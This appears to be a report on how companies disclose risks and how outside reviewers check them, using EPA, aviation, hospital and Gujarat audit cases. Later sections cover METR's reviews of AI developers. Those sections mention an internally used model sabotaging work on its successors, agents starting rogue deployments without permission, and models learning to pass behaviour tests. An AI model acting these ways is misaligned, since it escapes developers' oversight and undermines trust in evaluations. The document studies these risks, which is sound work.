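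Companies don't always delay telling the public about risks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in its hacking ability, before releasing it. Those results may have helped advertise the model, but outsiders got a warning before most of them could use it.

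### When staff already use the model

Even a system card published on the day of release can be late, because the developer's own staff may have used the model for months. Anthropic has disclosed that Mythos was "widely used internally" late in its development. A model that writes code for training its successors could introduce errors or sabotage the work long before any customer sees it. Outsiders who first learn about this risk from the system card learn too late to respond while the model is only in internal use.

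If a company never releases a model, it may never publish a system card for it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her account draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, including whether to keep the strongest future models for internal use only. Doing so might be safer for the public, but it would also remove the release that normally prompts a safety report. OpenAI told her that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

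The law covers part of this gap. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for reports that describe how a developer uses a model, including to build and test other models. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what a company must disclose about internal use or what it must make public. Anthropic's August risk report did disclose an unreleased model.

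Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on four subjects:

- What the model can do, including its scores on tests of AI research and how it differs from the public models.
- What staff use it for, how long it works without human direction, and how much of its work on training other models an expert reviews.
- What safeguards are in place, and whether anyone has tried to defeat them.
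- Who may use it, which uses are forbidden, and what the company will do if it behaves badly.

They apply this to any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use it too. Under a narrower definition, a developer that had a model training its successor could avoid reporting this by also selling the model to the public.

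The researchers would let companies publish summaries when full details would help competitors or people trying to evade the safeguards. Regulators or trusted outsiders would get the rest. In some cases, the public would hear only after a short delay. The researchers concede that this wouldn't fully remove a company's fear of embarrassment, because regulators might still dislike what they read.

They suggest reporting test scores after every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A company could argue about whether an update was major, just as GM could keep discussing whether it was ready to declare a defect. The 90-day limit would apply even if the company never decided.

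## What companies report when they are promised leniency or confidentiality

GM's five days for reporting a defect began only after three vice presidents had voted. The reporting period starts much earlier under the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Audit Policy*, which since 1995 has offered lower fines to companies that find, report and correct their own violations of environmental law. A company has 21 days to report, counted from when anyone working for it has reasonable grounds to think that a violation may have occurred. Under a rule like this, the heater company's 21 days would have started in October, when the engineer saw four heaters stay on. Her manager would have had three weeks to ask his three questions, instead of six months.

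Leniency and confidentiality both make it less risky for a company to know about a problem. Pollution is a good area for studying how companies respond, because the EPA records both the violations they disclose and what its own inspectors find.

### What EPA offers

An EPA fine usually has two parts, one for the gravity of the violation and one to recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays nothing for gravity, though EPA can still collect the savings. A company that meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic audit gets 75% off the gravity part. If a fine consists of $100,000 for gravity and $20,000 for savings, the first company would pay at most $20,000 and the second at most $45,000. EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution if the company meets the conditions that apply,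 and not to routinely ask for audit reports.

In return, the company has to disclose the violation before a regulator would probably have found it. It must usually correct the problem within 60 days, prevent it from happening again and cooperate with EPA. Companies can't use the policy for a violation that they repeated at the same site within three years, or for one that did serious harm or may have put people in imminent and substantial danger. They also can't use it for violations they found through monitoring that the law already required.

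### Six hundred violations, mostly batteries

EPA tended to measure the policy's success by how many companies used it. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and Sanchirico looked at what the violations were and found that, of the 600 highlighted in a 1998 EPA newsletter, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid.

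The battery example involved only one company, so the researchers went through EPA's paper files on the 137 cases that companies had disclosed between 1994 and 1999. These cases contained about 3,400 violations. The researchers classified each violation using EPA's ordinary enforcement categories, then compared them with more than 20,000 violations that EPA had pursued in the usual way, through its own administrative proceedings or in court.

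| | Disclosed under the policy | EPA's administrative cases | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share concerning reporting or record-keeping | 91.5% | about 18% | about 4% |
| Average proposed fine per violation | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

Across both kinds of ordinary case, reporting and record-keeping made up 17% of the violations. Many of the ordinary records didn't state the type of violation, but even if all of those had concerned reporting, the difference from the disclosed cases would still have been very large. A few companies also disclosed hundreds of violations at once, which could have distorted the percentages. But when the researchers counted only the first violation in each record, reporting faults still accounted for over 70% of the disclosed cases.

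A reporting violation isn't necessarily minor. A fire crew that doesn't know what a warehouse contains may be in more danger than anyone living near a slow leak. The researchers therefore used the fine EPA proposed before any reduction as a rough measure of seriousness, and disclosed violations had lower fines. Companies that broke the rule requiring annual reports on toxic chemicals faced an average proposed fine of $13,103 if they had disclosed the violation and $19,845 if they hadn't. For two other chemical-reporting rules, though, disclosed violations had higher fines.

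The difference in the types of violation is a more reliable finding than the difference in fines. A few very large cases probably raise the average fine in ordinary cases. For one rule about hazardous-waste paperwork, the average proposed fine was zero in the disclosed cases and $14,256 in the administrative ones. The disclosed violations may have been trivial, but officials may also see little point in calculating a fine they are about to waive.

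The pattern also seems to have lasted. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) counted about 545 disclosures a year through EPA's online system, more than half of them under the chemical-reporting law that GTE had broken. That law now has its own category in the system. In fiscal 2025, EPA received 538 disclosures or new agreements with companies that had just bought a site, according to its *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026).

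### Why companies confess the small things

Poor terms alone can't explain this pattern. If the policy were simply a bad deal, companies would disclose few violations of any kind. Pfaff and Sanchirico offer a better explanation, based on how EPA divides the fine. Let F be the total fine, x the share of it that reflects gravity, and p the chance that EPA will discover the violation by itself. A company that reports pays F(1 − x), while one that keeps quiet expects to pay pF. Reporting is cheaper when

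x > 1 − p.

GTE had saved only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, while the gravity part of its fine was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Confessing was therefore worthwhile if GTE thought its chance of being caught was more than about 2%. A factory that saved a lot by not replacing a worn-out filter, so that gravity makes up only half of its fine, should confess only if it thinks EPA is more likely than not to find out. Doubling both parts of every fine wouldn't change either decision, because F cancels out of the formula. The researchers knew how the fine was divided in only seven other disclosed cases. In five of them, the savings were 2% of the fine or less, which fits the explanation but hardly tests it.

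EPA also can't waive what a company may owe to other people, and many environmental laws let private citizens sue polluters. A form filed late rarely gives anyone grounds to sue, but an illegal discharge into a river might, even after it has stopped. A company that reports the discharge could save on its fine and then owe much more to people downstream.

The policy's conditions must also explain some of the difference, because they exclude the most harmful violations and any that a company finds through compulsory monitoring. A large plant is likely to learn about many of its illegal emissions through that monitoring. Missing forms are less likely to be excluded this way, because usually nobody discovers them until someone looks for them.

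The most cynical possibility is that companies confess small faults to look cooperative and draw attention away from large ones, which would be pure reputation management. Pfaff and Sanchirico asked EPA staff whether disclosing made inspections less likely and got "nuanced and inconclusive" answers. Companies trying to distract regulators would produce this pattern, but so would the division of the fine, even if no company were hiding anything.

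Finally, some companies may find serious leaks, repair them and tell nobody. If EPA later learns of the violation, they get no reduction in their fine, even though the river is as clean as if they had reported the leak. EPA's count would miss these cases, so a list made up mostly of batteries doesn't prove that companies look only for batteries. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose fining companies less if they have investigated, even if they disclosed nothing. That would cover these cases too, and they suggest that EPA try it.

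### Whether the companies improved

The policy's value depends more on whether companies pollute less after disclosing violations than on what they disclose. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied this among plants covered by the Clean Air Act. They matched each plant that had disclosed a violation with plants in the same industry that hadn't, but that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The matched sample had 19,986 plants, 688 of which had disclosed violations. They then compared how the two groups changed over the following years.

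They measured pollution by the number of *one-time releases*, or escapes of toxic chemicals outside normal operations, such as when a tank ruptures. This was more sensible than counting citations, which would fall if inspectors visited less often, even if nothing had improved. Plants in the sample averaged 1.7 releases a year before disclosing. Afterward, they had 20% fewer than expected from the comparison group, or about one fewer every three years.

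The improvement was concentrated among plants with clean records, whose releases fell by 23%. Releases fell by 7% among plants with a recent violation or enforcement action, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was borderline statistically significant. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the version published three years later, concluded that disclosing companies improved both their compliance with the law and their environmental performance.

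These results are compatible with Pfaff and Sanchirico's. A plant could count as a discloser by confessing to a missing form, so the studies conflict only if a trivial confession means that nobody was looking for anything else. Someone checking whether the plant has filed every chemical form has to walk around with a list of tanks, and may notice that one is cracked. A New Jersey regulator gave the researchers a similar example, saying that regular audits keep in repair the walls that must surround outdoor tanks in case they burst.

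The studies could also be reconciled if something other than disclosure caused the improvement. For example, a conscientious new manager might both disclose the missing forms and replace the old tanks. Matching plants on past inspections and violations wouldn't detect the change of manager. The two groups had similar trends in releases before the disclosures, which is some evidence against this explanation, but a change that happened at the same time as the disclosure wouldn't appear in those earlier trends. The plants also report their own releases. If disclosing made them report more carefully, the true improvement was larger than 20%, but if it led them to underreport releases to protect their reputation, the improvement was smaller.

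An official deciding where to send inspectors can use a confession as a sign that a plant is well run, whether or not confessing made the plant better. But anyone deciding whether to create a similar policy for another industry needs to know if confessing leads to improvements, because rewarding companies that were already well run doesn't prevent accidents.

Inspectors seemed to treat disclosure as a sign of quality, at least from some plants. After disclosing, plants with clean records received 23% fewer inspections than similar plants that hadn't disclosed. Plants with bad records saw no such reduction, so if they were disclosing small faults to avoid inspections, it apparently didn't work. One inspector told the researchers that he would be more suspicious of a plant that disclosed, because a plant that makes a mistake in one area is probably making mistakes in others.

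In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied what makes plants covered by the Clean Air Act keep their commitments to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment or had a history of poor compliance.

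Together, these findings suggest a problem with the usual reward of fewer inspections for companies that confess. If close surveillance makes companies keep their promises, a regulator that stops visiting them may gradually weaken the reason to trust them. The clean plants in the earlier study improved despite the drop in inspections, but inspectors were still visiting, and few plants were likely to expect the visits to end for good.

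Surveillance also affects whether companies confess, since a lower p reduces the expected penalty for staying silent. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Shift to Prioritize Compliance Seen Easing Enforcement Focus* reports that an EPA memo of December 2025 told enforcement staff to begin by asking how a company could return to compliance most quickly, and to favour outreach and training. In the fiscal year that ended two months before the memo, EPA concluded 2,127 civil enforcement cases, the most in nine years. If the memo leads to fewer inspections, the formula predicts fewer disclosures too, and those involving the largest savings for the company should disappear first.

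### Going further than EPA

Many states thought EPA's offer was too small. Oregon passed the first law protecting environmental audits in 1993, and by August 2001 another 25 states had some form of audit protection. Twenty states had both an *audit privilege*, which keeps the documents from a company's audit out of court, and *audit immunity*, which removes penalties for violations that the company reports and corrects. In Texas, a company that audits itself and discloses what it finds can get immunity from civil and administrative penalties under any state environmental, health or safety rule, as Mondaq's *EPA's Compliance First Directive Creates Pathway for Preemption of Citizen Suits* describes.

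EPA called state audit privilege and immunity laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that adopted them. Under its own policy, EPA can still recover any money a company gained or saved through a violation, so a company can't profit by polluting for years and then confessing. A state that gives complete immunity loses that safeguard. A privilege lets a company keep its audit secret from the people living next to the plant.

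The few studies of these laws' effects have not found much benefit. A 1998 survey for the National Conference of State Legislatures found no sign that plants in states with such laws audited themselves more. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that plants were more likely to disclose violations if they had immunity for what they disclosed, but also if regulators had recently inspected or penalized them. More disclosures don't necessarily mean less pollution. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) studied producers of hazardous waste in Michigan, which offers both privilege and immunity, and found that auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance. Their result concerns waste rather than air, and a longer period, so it doesn't directly contradict Toffel and Short's, but it gives little support for offering companies still more protection.

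### How pilots report their mistakes

The best-known example of protected reporting is in aviation, where the protection goes to individuals rather than companies. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and barely missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

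The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. The *Aviation Safety Reporting System* works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of what happened. The form has a separate strip with the person's name and contact details.
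2. Analysts read the report. They pass accounts of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached, because the programme doesn't protect them.
3. If a hazard is urgent, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it, such as the FAA or an airport.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy.
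5. NASA removes other details that could identify anyone, including the names of airlines and the exact date and time, and adds selected reports to a public database.

The returned strip proves that the reporter filed. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, perhaps from radar, it can still investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot filed within ten days, had no violation in the previous five years, and made the mistake inadvertently. The mistake also mustn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA may not use the report itself as evidence. Like the rule in *Upjohn*, the arrangement protects the communication but not the event.

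These reports are useful for finding hazards that nobody had thought to count and for learning why people make mistakes. For example, radar can show that an aircraft descended too early, and the pilot can explain that two symbols on the chart looked alike, so the publisher knows what to change.

These reports to NASA can't show how often anything happens. Suppose pilots make a certain mistake 1,000 times in one year and report it 30% of the time, giving 300 reports. The next year, a newsletter describes the problem, and pilots make the mistake only 800 times but report it 60% of the time. Reports rise to 480 even though pilots made fewer mistakes. Immunity distorts the numbers further, because a pilot who thinks radar caught the mistake has more reason to file than one who thinks nobody noticed. Two crew members may also report the same event, and NASA doesn't verify most of what they write.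 At best, the reports establish that something happened at least a certain number of times.

The programme's effect on safety is hard to measure for similar reasons, and for a long time nobody tried very hard. Toffel and Short mention that in 2004 congressional auditors found that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for evaluating it. The programme's reputation rests mostly on particular hazards it revealed.

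The FAA has a separate programme that lets airlines avoid a fine if they disclose their own violations and stop them at once. This leniency can go wrong when nobody acts on what an airline discloses. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 of its aircraft, but it kept flying them for more than a week with the knowledge of an FAA supervisor. Inspections then found cracks in several of them. A year later, the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, after two of its own inspectors had taken the matter to Congress.

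### How hospitals report theirs

In 2000, the Department of Veterans Affairs had NASA build a version of the aviation system for its hospitals. Congress took a different approach for hospitals in general. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets them send reports and analyses of their mistakes to a *patient safety organization*, a body that collects such material from many hospitals and advises them. The material is confidential, and patients usually can't obtain it in a lawsuit, even if no lawyer was involved.

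The hospital gets confidentiality but no immunity. A surgeon who operates on the wrong knee can still lose a lawsuit or a licence, and the patient can still obtain the medical record. A hospital can't make an existing document confidential by sending a copy to a patient safety organization, just as the heater engineer couldn't protect her notebook by sending it to a lawyer.

Unreported events are easier to study in hospitals than in aviation because patients have charts. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services had doctors review the records of a sample of Medicare patients to find cases where care had harmed them. Investigators then asked the hospitals whether their own incident reporting systems had recorded those events. The systems had recorded about 14% of them, according to a report published in 2012.

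For about 61% of the events, staff hadn't thought there was anything to report, often because the harm was a known side effect or a common complication. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. Fear of lawsuits therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason events went unreported, and a promise of confidentiality can't do much when a nurse doesn't see anything to report. The heater company's complaints desk likewise didn't recognize the scorched carpets as something to report.

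The boundary between protected analysis and ordinary records has also caused lawsuits. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of medical mistakes, and state law requires hospitals to keep incident reports. A hospital in Jacksonville argued that its reports were confidential under the federal law because they were in its patient safety system. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled against it, reasoning that a hospital can't use the federal law to withhold records that the state requires it to make. Other hospitals had reason to want the opposite ruling, which would have let them decide what patients could see by choosing where to file it.

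### Protecting the analysis and disclosing the facts

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose a similar division for cyberattacks. The law would protect a company's analysis of an attack even if no lawyer was involved, but the company would have to disclose specified facts.

This should help the company learn, because investigators could write a full report for the people who make the repairs without pretending its purpose was legal advice. The hospital law suggests that such protection can work, but that it won't make people report what they don't recognize as a problem.

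Whether a disclosure rule holds companies accountable depends on which facts they must disclose. After a cyberattack, the obvious ones are when the intruders got in, how they did it, what they took and which precautions were missing. Most of these leave traces in the company's systems before anyone investigates. A company that refused to investigate might avoid understanding this evidence, but it wouldn't prevent the evidence from existing. Requiring companies to disclose these facts therefore gives them little extra reason not to investigate.

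Product tests are different because there was no failure rate to disclose until the engineer knocked over 40 used heaters. If the list included test results, the company would again have a reason not to run the test. If it left them out, an injured customer would learn about the scorched carpets but not that one in ten old heaters stays on. An AI developer's pre-release tests have the same problem. The proposal works much better for investigating problems that have already occurred than for finding potential ones.

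It could also leave companies with too little reason to make repairs, as legal privilege can. In the earlier example, the repair cost $10 million more than leaving the defect alone, and a jury that learned what the company knew would add $20 million. With the analysis protected, the company would make the repair only if it thought its opponents had at least an even chance of using the disclosed facts to prove what it knew. A bare list of dates and complaints might not give them that chance.

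One possible solution is to follow EPA's policy, which makes leniency depend on correcting the violation, usually within 60 days. A law could likewise protect an analysis only if the company repaired the defect or warned its customers by a fixed date. The engineer could then describe the four failures frankly, and her manager would lose the protection by doing nothing about them until April. The company might still argue about what counts as a repair, and it would fear the test somewhat more if the remedy was expensive.

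Some accountability would still disappear. The Meta team's chat about its slides is valuable because it contains people's reasons, and a broad protection for internal analysis could cover that kind of conversation. Victims would learn what happened to them but lose much of the evidence about why the company let it happen. An exception for deliberate concealment would recover some of that evidence, but someone would have to suspect the concealment first. The company would also draw up the list of facts from a file its opponents couldn't see. Workday's lawyers turned test data into protected material by choosing and arranging it, and a company could try the same with a list of dates. Unless someone independent can compare the list with the protected file, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the company left out the worst fact.

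## Whether outside reviewers correct the problem

An independent reviewer could compare a company's public account with its private files, but the company usually chooses the reviewer and often pays for the review. A field experiment in India tested how much this matters by changing the arrangement for some factories but not others.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Most of these factories hire and pay a private audit firm, which visits in three seasons, measures the pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. Under the rules, audit teams needed new certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

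Hardly anyone trusted the audits. Auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Taking the measurements would have cost an auditor more than that, so some auditors were presumably inventing the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. The researchers picked half of the factories at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

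1. Each factory had to use an auditor whom the experiment assigned to it at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements, in the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which factories the agency would visit.
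4. From the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the agency's.

The repeat measurements made it risky for auditors to make up readings. If the agency had a 20% chance of checking each factory, an auditor who made up readings at five factories faced a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that the agency would check at least one of them.

Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the agencies to a random sample of factories under the old system. Auditors' readings at these factories were too low by an average of 0.3 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings vary. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Carelessness would have produced errors in both directions,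 without a cluster just below the limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot that damage people's lungs, but 59% actually did, according to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors' average readings rose enough to close between 50% and 70% of the gap with the true readings. The researchers also measured pollution at all the factories about six months after the last audit visit. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories.

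### Which change deserves the credit

Because the researchers chose the factories at random, the experiment shows that the new system as a whole caused both the more truthful reports and the cleaner factories. But every factory under the new system got the same package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Assigning auditors at random prevented a factory from replacing one who gave it a bad report. The repeat measurements exposed false readings, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose if the regulator took away their certification. Duflo and colleagues found signs that linking pay to accuracy in the second year helped by itself, but that evidence doesn't come from a random comparison. A government that copied only the central pool would have no good reason to expect an 80% drop in false reports.

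The experiment shows that the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. Earlier psychological research had suggested that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, at least, changing the terms auditors worked under was enough to change what they reported.

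Gujarat's old system failed even though it already had certification and compulsory rotation of auditors, which suggests that rotation may achieve little if the client picks the next auditor. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission recommended compulsory rotation for American company auditors around 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it.

The factories probably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to believe the new audits and act on them. The regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, and it saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. The more truthful audits might have had much less effect if they had gone to an agency without such powers.

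### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers of AI developers mostly work by agreement with the company, with no regulator expecting the results. METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 shows how much the terms can vary, even between the same two organizations.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave the reviewers an unredacted copy, which included five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic had published the report in February but gave METR a revised draft on 3 March, so METR published a review of each version and an appendix explaining how the reviews differed.

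In May METR also published two reviews of Anthropic's February report on automated research. METR accepted the report's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. The second review covered the revisions Anthropic planned to make, but METR advised readers to use the original review.

That advice matters when a company publishes a weak argument and repairs it after a reviewer points out the faults. If the reviewer then publishes only a verdict on the repaired version, readers will get a better argument but won't learn that the company's own checks let the weak one through. Anthropic had done an internal review of the report, which it shared with METR. Whatever that review found, the published report still counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

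METR also did what an internal review should have done by recommending changes that could improve the next assessment, including a larger survey with more precise answers. METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get, so even a better survey might have been weak evidence.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section of Anthropic's August report on misaligned models. They called their review relatively lightweight because they relied only on the report's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal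 version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic didn't use its right to veto or redact this review, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing from the company. This is decent evidence that Anthropic was willing to accept public criticism, because a company concerned only with its reputation would have been tempted to remove the review's words "far from adequate".

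A company's power to veto publication can affect what readers see even when the company doesn't use it, because reviewers who know about it may choose milder words. Readers also can't tell how many reviews a company has stopped. If a company had vetoed two of five reviews, the public would see three and might assume there were no others.

### More access and less published evidence

Anthropic changed the terms that autumn. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes giving a METR team "employee-like access" in order to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's. The team had six people, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Such embedded assessments address the complaint by Brundage and colleagues that outsiders often can't see enough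 to judge the risk. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees had worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen of its staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. This access also let METR compare the company's public and private estimates of the speed-up.

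METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but it couldn't share most of its best evidence because Anthropic said it could help rivals and redacted it. Under the agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

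Because METR had the right to disclose the redactions, readers know that more evidence exists, though they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. Without that disclosure, they would have seen a striking conclusion with thin support and might have thought METR had little else to go on. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Other experts might therefore have reached a different estimate from the same files. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speed-up had been 1.3x or 3x instead of about 2x.

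The October review relied on a single document and was published in full, while the November assessment involved eleven weeks inside the company and was published without most of its key evidence. The subject may explain part of this difference, since data on how a company speeds up its research are especially useful to rivals. But deeper access will generally give reviewers more confidential information that they can't publish. It can make their conclusions more reliable but harder for anyone else to check.

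### Parliament asks for the full text

The redactions soon caused a dispute with the British Parliament. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee that covers business and science, asked Anthropic in a letter for the complete assessment within a week. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company could instead explain each redaction.

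In a letter dated 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland wrote that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). White gave the same reason as before for all the redactions but conceded the main objection: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it privately to a committee that had to judge the risks to the country. Byrne added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

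A wish to keep secrets from rivals explains why Anthropic would redact a public document. It explains less well why the company would refuse the second request, to show the same material in confidence, especially when METR's staff have already seen it. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a committee is more likely to leak than a small team of evaluators, or that other parliaments would ask next, but White's letter mentioned neither concern.

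The redactions also don't look like an attempt to hide METR's main finding, since Anthropic let METR publish it and White wrote that the company broadly agreed with it. Still, outsiders who suspect the real speed-up is higher or lower than METR's estimate can't use the redacted evidence to argue their case. The company might benefit from that even if the redactions were meant only to protect its secrets.

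### Reviewing without an agreed measurement

Six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that relying on judgements outsiders can't examine would hold the field back. She thinks outside groups should eventually verify companies' safety claims, but she worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make standard claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on tests of good behaviour only because it learned in training to do well on them.

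The auditors in Gujarat had a much easier job than METR. The law set a limit for each pollutant, and a second team could return to the same pipe or chimney and measure again. If METR and Anthropic disagree about how a model would behave in a situation that has never occurred, no agency can settle the disagreement by taking another measurement. The closest equivalent might be to give the same private evidence to another group of experts and have them reach a conclusion before seeing METR's. If the two groups disagreed widely, readers would learn that the result depended heavily on who interpreted the evidence.

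Cotra's argument supports making the evidence public so that people can use it to develop standards. Publication would let many more experts look for mistakes than any private second review would. But some evidence could help people misuse a model, and some would be valuable to competitors, so full publication isn't always possible. Private review is most defensible for those parts, but it is a poor substitute for publication where the company could release the evidence safely.

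### Four companies and a silent exit

METR tried to get more control over publication in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside the companies could start a *rogue deployment*, in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its strongest internal models, the text of their reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to stop.

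METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could use. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits in response to their comments. This improved on earlier agreements that let companies review and approve METR's reports.

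The pilot also let any company withdraw without public disclosure until it had approved any of its information for the public report. Readers know that four companies finished, but they can't tell whether any others started and withdrew. As in Dye's model, outsiders can't distinguish a company that never agreed to a review from one that withdrew because it expected bad results.

METR was unusually frank about the pilot's other limits. Companies could redact or anonymize their private information, and METR noted this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It admitted that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers could learn little about which one had the weakest safeguards.

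METR said its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected both the terms and its later decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Those are sensible reasons to cut any claim, but METR mentioned applying them only to unflattering ones. If it held flattering claims to a lower standard, the report would be slightly too favorable even if every sentence were true. METR stands by its conclusions, and its disclosure at least lets readers allow for this possible bias.

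The pilot had another advantage over most system cards. METR assessed companies during a fixed period, regardless of what they were releasing, and planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. A fixed schedule can cover models that only a company's staff use. It also gives the company less control over timing, provided it can't withdraw.

### Whether companies act on the findings

An outside review can be independent and correct without leading the company to change anything. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looks for evidence of how companies responded after outsiders reported problems. The researchers collected 449 evaluations of leading AI models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and other organizations. These evaluations contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 described a potential safety hazard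 in an identifiable company's model. The researchers judged 179 of these hazards to involve a significant risk.

The researchers found no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if the company described a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 hazards in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

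Companies may have acted on some of the 154 findings behind the 86% figure. A developer might repair a fault quietly, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the people who showed it was needed. A company worried about lawsuits might do this on its lawyers' advice, since publicly explaining a repair amounts to admitting there was a danger. If companies quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%, instead of 14%. The study can't show which figure is closer to the truth, and customers can't tell whether a particular problem still exists.

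This uncertainty makes outside review less useful even if companies are conscientious. An evaluator who finds a weakness needs to know whether the company has fixed it, whether the fix works, and whether the next model has the same weakness. The Belfer researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking repairs. In a simple version, the company would have a deadline to accept each finding or explain why it disagreed, and the reviewer would test any repair.

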